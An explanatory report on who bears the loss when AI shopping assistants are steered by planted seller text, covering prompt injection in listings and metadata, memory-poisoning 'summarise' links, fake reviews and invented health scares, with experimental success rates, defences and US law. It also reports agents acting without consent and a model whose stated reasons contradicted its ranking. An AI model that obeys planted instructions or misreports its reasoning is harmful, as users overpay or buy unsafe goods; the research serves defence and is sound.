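# Who is liable when a manipulated AI assistant steers users to harmful purchases?

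## What can go wrong when an AI assistant shops for someone, and who is involved?

AI assistants run on language models, which are software that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. Many assistants now recommend products, and some also place the order and pay. Like a shopper, they read product listings, reviews and online store pages. Sellers write much of that text, and some have begun writing it to influence what the assistant picks. The user can then end up with a bad product or a bad price. The main parties who might bear that loss are the user, whoever planted the text, and the company that offers the assistant.

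Long-standing US statutes on electronic transactions already cover purchases that software makes, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Liability is hard to settle mainly because several bodies of law apply at once, each with its own tests, and they can make different parties pay for the same purchase. The industry also lacks common standards. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, quotes Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya, who was describing this lack of standards when telling a conference panel in June that "liability is wide open right now and being negotiated company to company".

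### Shopping assistants in late 2026

Most people still use assistants to research purchases rather than to make them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Similarly, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. So the usual case is probably still a recommendation that a person reads and then acts on.

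AI assistants are quickly becoming able to complete purchases. At the June panel, Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, said that customers still had no easy way to make an AI agent complete a purchase. By then, OpenAI had retreated from Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for buying inside a chat. In October, Google launched Universal Cart in the US. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) describes a cart inside Google Search and the Gemini app that holds goods from several retailers and takes payment through Google Pay.

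OpenAI followed in November with ChatGPT Wallet, opening it first to US subscribers on its Pro plan. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), so even a small share of them shopping this way would make a lot of purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once, and the agent finds the goods. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI expects users to eventually replace individual approvals with limits on spending, categories or periods.

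Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, already offers something close to that. It can track an item's price and buy the item automatically when the price drops (Godwin, 2026, *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature*). By late October it handled more than 100 kinds of shopping task, from subscriptions to refunds, for all of Amazon's US customers, according to Sood (2026, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*).

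How much of a purchase an AI assistant can handle depends on the shop and the country. Amazon blocks outside agents, while the shopping channel QVC lets them complete purchases. Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the British consumer group Which?, that fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require the buyer's active consent at the point of sale.

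### The parties

The user is the person who asks for a product and whose money is at stake. The provider is the company that offers the assistant, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, or Amazon for Alexa. The model developer is the company that trained the language model. OpenAI and Google train their own models. A start-up that rents a model from one of them and builds a shopping app on it is only a provider, and it may know very little about how the model was trained to distinguish instructions from product descriptions.

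The seller is the business that sells the goods, and new checkout services don't change that. Under Universal Cart, each retailer remains the seller of record, meaning the business that is officially party to the sale, and handles confirmations and support. Under ChatGPT Wallet, businesses keep control of pricing, delivery and returns. Users are likely to see the retailer as the seller too. Maher told the June panel that if his agent bought a blazer from the Gap by mistake, he would complain to the Gap and expect a refund, whatever the terms and conditions said.

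The manipulator is a third party who plants content meant to change what the assistant recommends or buys. This is usually the seller or a marketer working for the seller, but it could also be a competitor or a fraudster.

Marketplaces and payment firms are also involved in the sale. A marketplace hosts listings from many sellers. One company can have several roles, as Amazon does by running a marketplace, selling goods itself and providing Alexa. The payment firm, a card network or a bank, moves the money and runs the dispute process through which a buyer can try to get it back. Ben Leventhal of the restaurant-rewards company Blackbird Labs pointed out on the same panel that merchants currently bear the loss from fraud in most online card purchases. He expects that to continue for agents in the meantime. But a manipulated purchase doesn't fit neatly into the category of card fraud, because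 the user did want a product of that kind and nobody stole the card.

### The space heater

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant for a space heater under $80. Suitable heaters are available at about that price. The assistant also reads the listing for a $140 heater, where the seller has inserted text telling AI assistants to choose it. The assistant treats the text as an instruction and chooses the $140 heater. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. The assistant's provider did not know about the text and took no money from the seller.

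| Version | What the heater does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works, no better than an $80 model | $60 overpaid |
| B | Is worthless | The full $140 |
| C | Catches fire | An injury, and $40,000 of property damage |

In each version, the assistant may have bought the heater itself or only recommended it to the user, who then bought it. If the assistant only recommended it, the user saw the $140 price before buying, and the provider can argue that the user made the decision. If the assistant bought the heater, the user may first learn the price from the receipt. An approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet falls between these two cases. It shows the total, which gives the user a fair chance to catch version A. It helps much less with versions B and C, because a total of $140 doesn't reveal that a heater is worthless or about to catch fire.

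*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50. By the same reasoning, a human shopper with an $80 limit would owe the user $60 in version A. Software has no money and no court can make it pay, so either a person or company involved in the purchase pays the $60 or the user bears the loss.

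### Manipulation, plain error and paid placement

The user could have ended up with the $140 heater even if no one had manipulated the assistant, because assistants make many mistakes on their own. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) describes a user whose agent booked a hotel without consent.

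AI assistants also make shopping mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. In November Visa (2026) published a test of such errors, in which 22 models from 12 laboratories took on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. The models had to find out what the customer needed through conversation and decline to buy if nothing fitted. They failed 42.8% of the runs; the best performers failed 17.8% and the worst 71.1%. This is not quite a rate of wrong purchases, because Visa also required a model to uncover enough information to justify its choice, so as to rule out lucky guesses. But NPR reports that in more than half of the failures the model recommended a product that did not match what the customer needed. That is over a fifth of all runs.

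Paid placement occurs when a seller's payment to the assistant's provider influences what the assistant recommends. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the assistant's provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a provider that charges sellers to be listed, or that favours its own goods, may violate antitrust and consumer protection law.

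In each of these cases, the user asks for a heater under $80 and ends up with one for $140, but the legal position is quite different. If the assistant simply made an error, there is no outside wrongdoer, and the argument is mostly about whether the provider should answer for its software. The Consumer Federation of America's *From AI Chatbots to Fake Sellers* argues that businesses should not escape responsibility just because AI generated the information. With paid placement, the provider has profited from the steering, so it is hard to present the result as an accident. With manipulation, someone else meant to mislead, and the provider can say that it was a victim too. But the culprit may well be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages or out of reach of the courts. A likely example is a seller that exists only as a marketplace account in another country.

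Telling these cases apart requires knowing why the assistant chose as it did, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies keep logs of what an agent did, when and why, partly to show that the user authorized the purchase. In the heater case, the same log could also help the user by showing that the assistant had read the seller's planted passage just before it chose.

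### Some legal vocabulary

Contract law enforces duties that people have agreed to. Tort law covers duties that people owe one another regardless of any agreement, such as the duty not to defraud others or carelessly injure them. The user in the heater case has a contract of sale with the seller and, through the terms of service, a contract with the provider. The provider may have written those terms to leave the loss with the user. The user will normally have no contract with a separate model developer, or with a marketer who wrote the planted passage for the seller, so a claim against either of them has to rest on tort or on a consumer protection statute.

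In tort law, someone suing for negligence has to show that the other side owed them a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and thereby caused them harm. Under strict liability, which US courts generally apply to businesses that make or sell defective products, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. In version C, the user could therefore win against the heater's manufacturer by proving that the heater was defective and caused the harm. One kind of defect is a flaw in the design, which lawyers often show by pointing to a feasible safer design. A negligence claim against the provider would depend on what precautions against planted text were reasonable. For a strict liability claim against the provider, the user would first have to establish that an AI assistant counts as a product.

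Liability depends as much on the kind of loss as on the kind of fault. Under the economic loss rule in US law, tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss from a disappointing product. Versions A and B involve only financial loss, so the user mostly has to rely on contract, consumer statutes or fraud, which courts often treat as an exception to the rule. Version C involves a burn and a damaged home, and the ordinary rules of tort apply to those. The economic loss rule still typically prevents the user from recovering the $140 for the heater in tort, because courts treat damage to the defective product itself as a financial loss. Negligence and product liability law, where much of the debate about AI takes place, is therefore weakest for the losses that bad shopping advice is most likely to cause.

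Finally, a user who sues for compensation has to prove a loss of their own. A regulator acts for the public and doesn't have to wait for a buyer to sue. The main regulators are the Federal Trade Commission in the US and the Competition and Markets Authority in Britain. The British regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer protection law. A user is unlikely to hire a lawyer over the $60 in version A. But if the same planted passage affects 100,000 users, they overpay by $6 million in total, and a regulator may think that worth pursuing. A fine alone would not repay them; the regulator would also have to obtain refunds.

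## How are assistants manipulated, and how often does it work?

A language model receives its input as one continuous text. When a user asks for a space heater under $80, the software around the model combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the listings it has fetched, and the model answers from the combined text. If a listing contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may act on it as though the user had given it. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) points out that the problem grows when several agents handle one purchase, because each passes text to the next and can pass a planted command along with it.

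Model developers label which words came from the user and which came from a web page, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. This training helps, but the model still has to read the page to do its job, and it may still obey instructions it finds there. Manipulation is harder to prevent in shopping because the assistant has to let sellers' words influence it. For example, the seller writes a heater's listed wattage, price and safety features. So a seller can often get the result it wants just by making claims, without giving the assistant any instructions.

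### The routes in

The heater case uses the most direct route, an instruction in the product listing. The seller can bury it in a long description or put it in parts of the page that software reads but people rarely see, such as metadata or image descriptions. A user who later opens the listing may therefore see nothing odd. For *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) captured 110 web sources while asking two models for restaurants, hotels and tours. In the text that reached the models, 101 of the sources had metadata lines and 96 had image descriptions.

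Sellers can also manipulate an assistant through its memory. Many assistants store facts about a user between conversations, such as a preferred brand or shoe size. If a seller uses a web page to add a false entry to that memory, the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. The entry can influence a purchase weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page.

Persuasive content can sway an assistant without being hidden. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured its effect in money. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a cue to one of them, a single sentence of sales talk such as a claim about how many customers had chosen it. Then they raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials, mostly on older models such as GPT-4o. At equal prices, six of the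 cues seemed about equally strong, each winning at least 95% of the time, but the markup that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On an $80 heater, the strongest cue would offset a markup of about $17. A sentence like that may be lawful advertising if it is true, and it would probably not be enough to sell a $140 heater to someone with an $80 limit.

Sellers can mislead an assistant with false content placed outside the product listing. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a seller truthfully states that its product is free of a certain substance, which does not exist. An assistant that looks up the substance finds web pages, planted by the seller, that link the substance to serious illness. It then marks down every rival that lacks the same assurance, although the listing contains no false claims and no instructions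 to the assistant. Davidson and colleagues surveyed 15 platforms and found that all of them require sellers' claims about their own products to be true, but none has a rule that protects an AI agent from steering.

Scammers can also fake entire online stores. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI bots have accidentally steered shoppers to fake stores built with AI. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models over 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, although Claude Opus never did.

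Fake reviews combine a false claim with a story. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added invented first-person testimonials to listings and had an AI rewrite each one, up to five times, until the product ranked first. The target product was among the top three results for 16.5% of queries without the testimonials and 66.7% with them. One car part, a valve hose, rose from tenth place to first after its listing included an invented customer's account of testing it against named rivals.

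### Microsoft's study of planted memories

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published evidence that ordinary businesses already try to manipulate AI assistants. They spent 60 days reviewing links to assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts meant to write a promotional entry into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

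Most of the companies used a button that offers to summarise a web page with AI. The button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A few prompts included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to remember. Most major assistants accept such links. Training a model to favour the user over web pages probably gives less protection against these prompts than against a planted listing, because the text arrives in the box where the user normally types.

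All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. One sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers promote them as a way to build a presence in AI memory, so a company needs little technical skill to do it.

The study counts attempts and gives no success rate. A link in an email doesn't show that anyone clicked it, that an assistant stored the entry, or that a later recommendation changed. Microsoft adds that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The researchers looked only at links in emails, so they would have missed buttons that appear only on websites, and they did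 not look for instructions in product listings. The 31 companies are therefore a minimum, and the study doesn't measure how common the practice is. Most of them also seem to have been promoting services or information, so applying the findings to purchases of goods takes some inference.

### What happens in experiments

Researchers can fill part of that gap by planting the text themselves and counting the results. Debi and colleagues tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. It relies on signed digital records, called mandates, of what the user wants, what is in the cart and what the user agrees to pay, and nobody can alter a mandate after the user has approved it. The researchers built a working shopping agent on the protocol with Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent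 ranked the shoes sensibly in ten runs without the instruction, but ranked that product first in all ten runs with it.

All the signatures in that experiment remained valid, because the protocol prevents tampering only after the agent has made its choice, and the planted text influences the choice itself. A user could therefore end up with valid cryptographic proof of having approved a $140 heater. But the experiment tested only one shopping request, repeated ten times on one older model with synthetic data. The ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted in only six of the ten runs. In the other four, the planted shoes partly fitted the request.

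Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, using search passages instead of products. They planted commands in passages and had models compare two or four passages at a time, with 4,096 comparisons for each combination of model and method. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B chose the passage with the planted command almost 100% of the time in many settings. But when GPT-4.1-mini had to put four passages in order, one type of command got its passage ranked first only about 40% of the time. Larger models were often more vulnerable, possibly because they are better at following instructions. The attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time against Flan-T5, an older family of models with a different architecture, but those models also failed to produce usable ranked lists.

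Caville and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked the models for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in a named city, saved the pages the models would read, and edited one page to promote a chosen business. An AI attacker had up to 20 tries with each of 23 techniques, or with eight of them in some runs. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of 160 runs on unedited pages. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first try. When the attacker used all 23 techniques, its success rate was 26% against Sonnet 5 and 61% against Haiku 4.5.

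In this experiment, models put the business first in 10 of 12 trials with visible ranking claims and ready-made lists, but in only 2 of 12 with visible orders to the model. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised an order and named the page it came from. It did worse with invented evidence, and in one run it repeated a made-up ranking and review score as fact. These results come from eight combinations of question and model. The researchers gave the model saved pages, so an edit that worked in the experiment might never reach the model through a live search.

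The experiment closest to the heater case is the shopping task in Jiang, Wang and colleagues' *AgentLAB* (2026). They told agents to prefer cheaper products that met the user's needs, then planted passages promoting quality or premium brands in product descriptions and search results. In one example, the user wanted a T-shirt for under $70. The agent bought one for $13.71 without the planted text and one for $49.99 with it. The $49.99 shirt was still within the user's limit, so the example is closer to a case where the user asked for the cheapest suitable heater than to one where the user set an $80 cap.

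The table shows how often the attack succeeded on each model, first without a defence and then with two simple ones. One defence repeats the user's request at every step. The other is a separate program that looks for malicious instructions in the pages the agent reads.

| Model | No defence | Request repeated | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
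| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |

These models were already ageing by late 2026. Apart from Sonnet 5, the most recent models in the academic tests are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which Davidson and colleagues used in October. Each model ranked seven listings, such as beauty products or food supplements, one of which carried the assurance about the invented substance. When the false health scare appeared as a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more likely to put that listing in the top two in most categories. GPT-5.4 and Grok mostly ignored the scare or even ranked the listing lower. None of these tests covers the flagship models of December 2026, which may well do better.

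How well a company's models resist manipulation depends on the kind of attack. A Claude model did best in AgentLAB's shopping task, but Claude models were among the most susceptible to the false health scare. That trick exploits the caution that developers want a model to have, so training a model to be more careful could make it more susceptible.

### What defences achieve, and what they cost

The AgentLAB figures suggest that even crude defences can help a lot. The detector cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%, and repeating the request cut it to 31.0%. But the detector made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, apparently because it missed the few attacks that worked on them. The figures also don't show how often the detector would flag an honest listing, which matters a great deal to sellers.

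Yu and colleagues tested a defense called SCI-Defense. A second model reads every listing and scores it for persuasion techniques, such as stacked endorsements or attacks on named rivals. The system then moves suspicious listings to the bottom of the results and records the reason. It caught 96.2% of the fake-review attacks and 89.6% of attacks that added a step-by-step argument for choosing the product. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that would have put a product in the top three.

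SCI-Defense also flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. At that rate, a marketplace with a million honest listings would wrongly demote about 12,000 of them. On a smaller set of queries, Yu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing every listing or cutting each one to 500 characters. Both methods stopped most attacks, but paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. However, SCI-Defense needs an extra model call for every listing, or ten for a typical set of results.

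The system misses some kinds of manipulation almost entirely. It caught only 1 of 120 texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, and fewer than 3% of listings with made-up statistics, although such texts also moved the rankings much less. The main tests used GPT-4o mini to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the listings, and a model may easily detect persuasion written in its own style. TopCited.ai, which is listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the system, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

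Debi and colleagues recommend checks that run outside the model, where planted text can't influence them. In the heater case, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the price at checkout with the user's $80 limit, then stop the order or ask the user. That would prevent the assistant from buying the $140 heater in all three versions, however persuasive the listing was, and honest sellers would lose very little. A manipulator could still get around the check by pricing a worthless or dangerous heater at $79.

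### What a court could take from this

A user who sues the provider for negligence needs to show that the harm was foreseeable. By December 2026 that should be fairly easy for planted instructions in general, because Microsoft, itself a provider, had warned about them publicly in February, and Caville and colleagues had reported their findings privately to Anthropic. A provider could still argue that a particular trick was unforeseeable. For example, Davidson and colleagues published the invented-substance scheme in October, hoping to do so before anyone used it, so a provider could more easily say that it didn't foresee that scheme in a purchase made last summer.

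A user can also cite the experiments to argue that a safer design existed. On AgentLAB's task, adding a detector stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks on four of the six models, and a price check would cost even less. The provider would answer that the tests used older models, that filters hurt honest sellers, and that a change that blocks one attack may enable another. These objections matter because the design defect test requires a feasible alternative, though the price check is the hardest of these safeguards to argue against.

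Proving that the planted text caused a particular purchase is much harder. Even if a log shows that the assistant read the passage before choosing the heater, the assistant might have chosen it anyway. Visa's test showed that assistants often pick unsuitable products when nobody is trying to trick them, and a seller accused of manipulation will say that this purchase was the same kind of mistake.

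An assistant's stated reasons don't reliably show whether it was manipulated. Davidson and colleagues compared what models said about the invented substance with what had happened to the ranking, and the two were inconsistent about 30% of the time. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the planted material fabricated but still promoted the product.

A better method is to rerun the purchase with and without the planted text, changing nothing else. Caville and colleagues did this by saving every page, keeping the pages in the same order and editing only one. Even then, when they replayed the edits that had worked, the business came first in 94% of runs on Haiku 4.5 but only 58% on Sonnet 5. To do the same, the heater's buyer would need all the listings as they stood that day, plus the exact model and settings. Caville and colleagues could do it only with Anthropic's tools, because the closest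 services from OpenAI and Google didn't let outsiders both capture and replay the pages. The buyer would probably need a court to order the provider to hand over its records, and the provider may not have kept them.

Reruns also give only a percentage, which a court has to apply to a single purchase. In an ordinary civil case, the user generally has to show that the planted text more likely than not caused the purchase. Suppose the assistant picks the $140 heater in 10 of 100 runs without the text and in 60 of 100 with it. If the text never stops the assistant from picking a heater it would otherwise have chosen, about 50 of those 60 purchases are due to the text, or 83%. If the assistant picks the heater in 40 runs without the text, only 20 of the 60 are due to it, and the user probably loses, even though the text made the purchase 50% more likely. On this reasoning, the planted text has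 to more than double the chance of the purchase.

The averages from Yu and colleagues suggest which kinds of manipulation would pass. Fake reviews raised the share of targeted products in the top three from 16.5% to 66.7%, so about three quarters of those placements were due to the reviews. Adding invented statistics to Amazon listings raised the share only from 7.1% to 7.9%, so about a tenth were due to the statistics. These figures measure placements rather than purchases, and an average is weak evidence about one heater, but the difference between the two methods is large.

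The user may find it easier to prove causation against the provider than against the seller. The claim against the seller depends on whether the assistant would have bought the heater without the planted text, while the claim against the provider can rest on whether a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the purchase. If the assistant made the purchase itself, a price check would have caught a $140 order whether manipulation or a mistake caused it, so the user might not have to prove why the assistant chose that heater.

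## Does the user have to pay for what the assistant bought?

The user bears the loss unless they can cancel the sale, reverse the payment, or win a claim against someone else. Contract law governs cancelling the sale, and separate rules on cards and bank accounts govern reversing the payment, so a user who can't do one may still be able to do the other.

### How software makes a binding contract

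In the US, the main statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It was written with systems in mind such as a carmaker's computer that sends orders to a supplier. The act defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other automated means, used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing it. An AI assistant that orders a heater by itself fits that definition.

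Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no one knew what the agents were doing or saw the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, as people do when they buy something from an online store. So the heater's buyer probably has a contract with the seller, whether the assistant placed the order or only recommended the heater.

However, section 14 removes only one objection to the sale, that no human looked at the order. According to the drafters' official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters also stressed that the Act is not a general contracting statute. Ordinary contract law, including its rules on mistake and fraud, still decides whether a sale is valid, so a user can argue that the seller tricked the assistant.

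### Whose act is it?

Software can't be a party to a contract, so the order has to count as some person's act. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes whatever the person's electronic agent does, because the agent is a tool. The comments explain that this prevents anyone from attributing the order to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999, the same business often did both. The user of an AI assistant operates it by typing a one-line request, but the provider has done nearly all the programming.

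The seller would say that the order is the user's, and a court would probably agree. The order carries the user's name, card and address, and the provider didn't intend to buy a heater. The user has an argument, though not a strong one, because the comments mention that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and they leave courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

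Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, describe another possibility, that the company providing an AI assistant might be the user's legal agent even though the assistant itself is not. The provider would then act for the user much as a human buyer would, and agency law would decide whether the purchase binds the user. The user authorized a heater under $80, so the provider had no actual authority to spend $140. The seller could still rely on apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes from appearances that an agent has permission.

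An honest retailer that receives a $140 order with valid card details could easily meet that test. A seller that planted the instruction would find it much harder, because it wrote the text to get orders that users had not asked for. But the user can lose this advantage by ratifying the purchase, which means accepting it afterward. A user who finds a $140 receipt in November and then runs the heater all winter has probably ratified it.

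### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered who is responsible for an AI agent's acts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, although the case was about hacking. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on websites. Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, by entering customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had told it to stay out. In March, a trial court had granted a preliminary injunction to stop the disputed conduct while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled it.

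The result depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The statute punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the judges took that to mean a person. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

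In this ruling, the judges interpreted only one term in the hacking law and its Californian equivalent, on the facts before them and before any trial. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. They also left open whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company would be the one gaining access. Perplexity had argued that its assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs, and a provider might cite the ruling to argue that whatever an assistant does is the user's act, including buying a $140 heater, but the judges did not decide that.

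Perplexity's argument about intent is at its weakest when someone has manipulated the assistant, because the assistant is then following an instruction that didn't come from the user. Amazon told the court that the assistant might not choose the best price for shoppers. The judges treated this as weak evidence of harm to Amazon and didn't decide what a shopper who overpaid could recover.

### Is a manipulated choice an error?

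Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo some errors. Suppose an online shopper types 10 heaters instead of 1, and the store offers no chance to catch the mistake. The buyer can cancel if they promptly tell the store, return the goods as instructed, and haven't used or benefited from them.

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that users could cancel an AI agent's purchases in the same way if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The official comments, however, limit this right to human error by an individual dealing with the other side's electronic agent. In the heater case, the user typed the right request, and the store received exactly the order the assistant sent. The comments call a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error", which falls outside this right. A confirmation screen would also defeat the claim, because it gives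 the user a chance to catch the error.

The answer may vary by state. Arizona Revised Statutes' *44-7010. Effect of change or error* follows the model wording and covers an error "made by the individual". Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 719.270* omits those words and covers an error made in dealing with the other side's electronic agent. A user in Nevada could argue that the statute covers an error the assistant made while dealing with the store's checkout, but would still have to persuade a court that being tricked counts as an error.

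Section 10 leaves most other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. The comments cite the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. Under its section 153, a party can cancel a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake made the deal materially worse for it, and it did not bear the risk of the mistake. The party must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

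This is probably the user's best contract argument against a seller who planted the text, because that seller caused the mistake. It is much weaker against an honest retailer whose listing was tampered with by a marketer or competitor. The user also has to identify a mistaken belief, and may never have thought about this heater before the receipt arrived. The most natural candidate is the belief that the assistant would stay under $80. The seller could reply that anyone who lets software shop unsupervised accepts the risk that it will choose badly. If the assistant only recommended the heater, the user saw the $140 price and wasn't mistaken about it.

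### Terms that put the loss on the user

Companies can try to settle in advance who pays through their terms of service. The US retailer Target updated its terms in March 2026 to cover AI shopping agents. Futurism reported that under the new terms, the customer would have to pay for any mistake by such an agent, including buying a very expensive version of the right item.

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) partly supports this. One sentence treats purchases by an AI agent that the customer has authorized as "transactions authorized by you", but another limits this to actions "within the scope of your approved permissions". Target also commits to evaluating disputes using the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorization and the applicable law. These provisions cover only agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and Target prohibits all others.

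In the heater case, a lot would depend on where the user had set the $80 limit. If the limit was part of the permissions the user approved for the agent, a $140 order falls outside them. Target could point to its broader sentence, but courts generally interpret an unclear consumer contract against the company that wrote it. If the permissions allowed the agent to place orders and the user mentioned $80 only in a chat, Target has a better case. Customers also have to review what the agent does and promptly report anything unauthorized. Someone who used an unapproved agent would be in a worse position, because they would have broken the terms and because customers accept responsibility for all activity under their accounts.

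Target disclaims responsibility for the conduct of outside agents, so the user has to seek a remedy from the assistant's provider. The provider's terms may put the responsibility back on the user. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists a Mercury clause that requires users to evaluate any AI output for accuracy before using it. That is fairly reasonable for someone reading a recommendation, but it makes little sense for an assistant that people use so that they don't have to check every purchase.

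US courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. They usually look for both an unfair process, such as a surprising clause deep in a non-negotiable form, and a harshly one-sided result. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers putting all responsibility on users may be vulnerable for this reason. A term that makes users pay for orders within a limit they chose would probably survive. A term that makes the user pay $140 despite an $80 limit is easier to attack, because the provider could have prevented the purchase with a price check and the user had no way to stop it. In Britain, too, an unfair term does not bind a consumer.

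Section 10 also stops companies from contracting out of its error rules. But this protection is limited because the law of mistake lets a contract assign the risk of a mistake to one side, and a clause like Target's may do that. Target's terms also send most disputes to individual arbitration and bar class actions, so customers with the same complaint couldn't combine their small claims.

### When a card charge counts as unauthorized

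US payment law distinguishes charges the cardholder didn't authorize from charges the cardholder authorized and now regrets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), part of Regulation Z, a credit card charge is unauthorized only if someone other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 for an unauthorized charge, according to a federal appeals decision published by FindLaw.

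A charge by a thief meets both conditions, but a manipulated assistant's order probably doesn't, because the user connected the card so that the assistant could shop with it. A private spending limit may not help the user much. In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 Alabama appeals case, a cardholder lent a card to a business associate with instructions to spend no more than $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the cardholder had authorized the use by voluntarily handing over the card, and so owed the full amount. It made an exception for people who hand over a card because of fraud or duress, but that exception doesn't fit the heater case well, because the seller tricked the assistant only after the user had connected the card.

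The definition also refers to card use by a "person" other than the cardholder, and software is not a person. If a court treats the assistant as the user's tool, the user made the charge. If the court decides that the provider used the card, the user would still have to show that the $80 limit removed even apparent authority to spend $140, because the user had given the provider permission to shop with the card.

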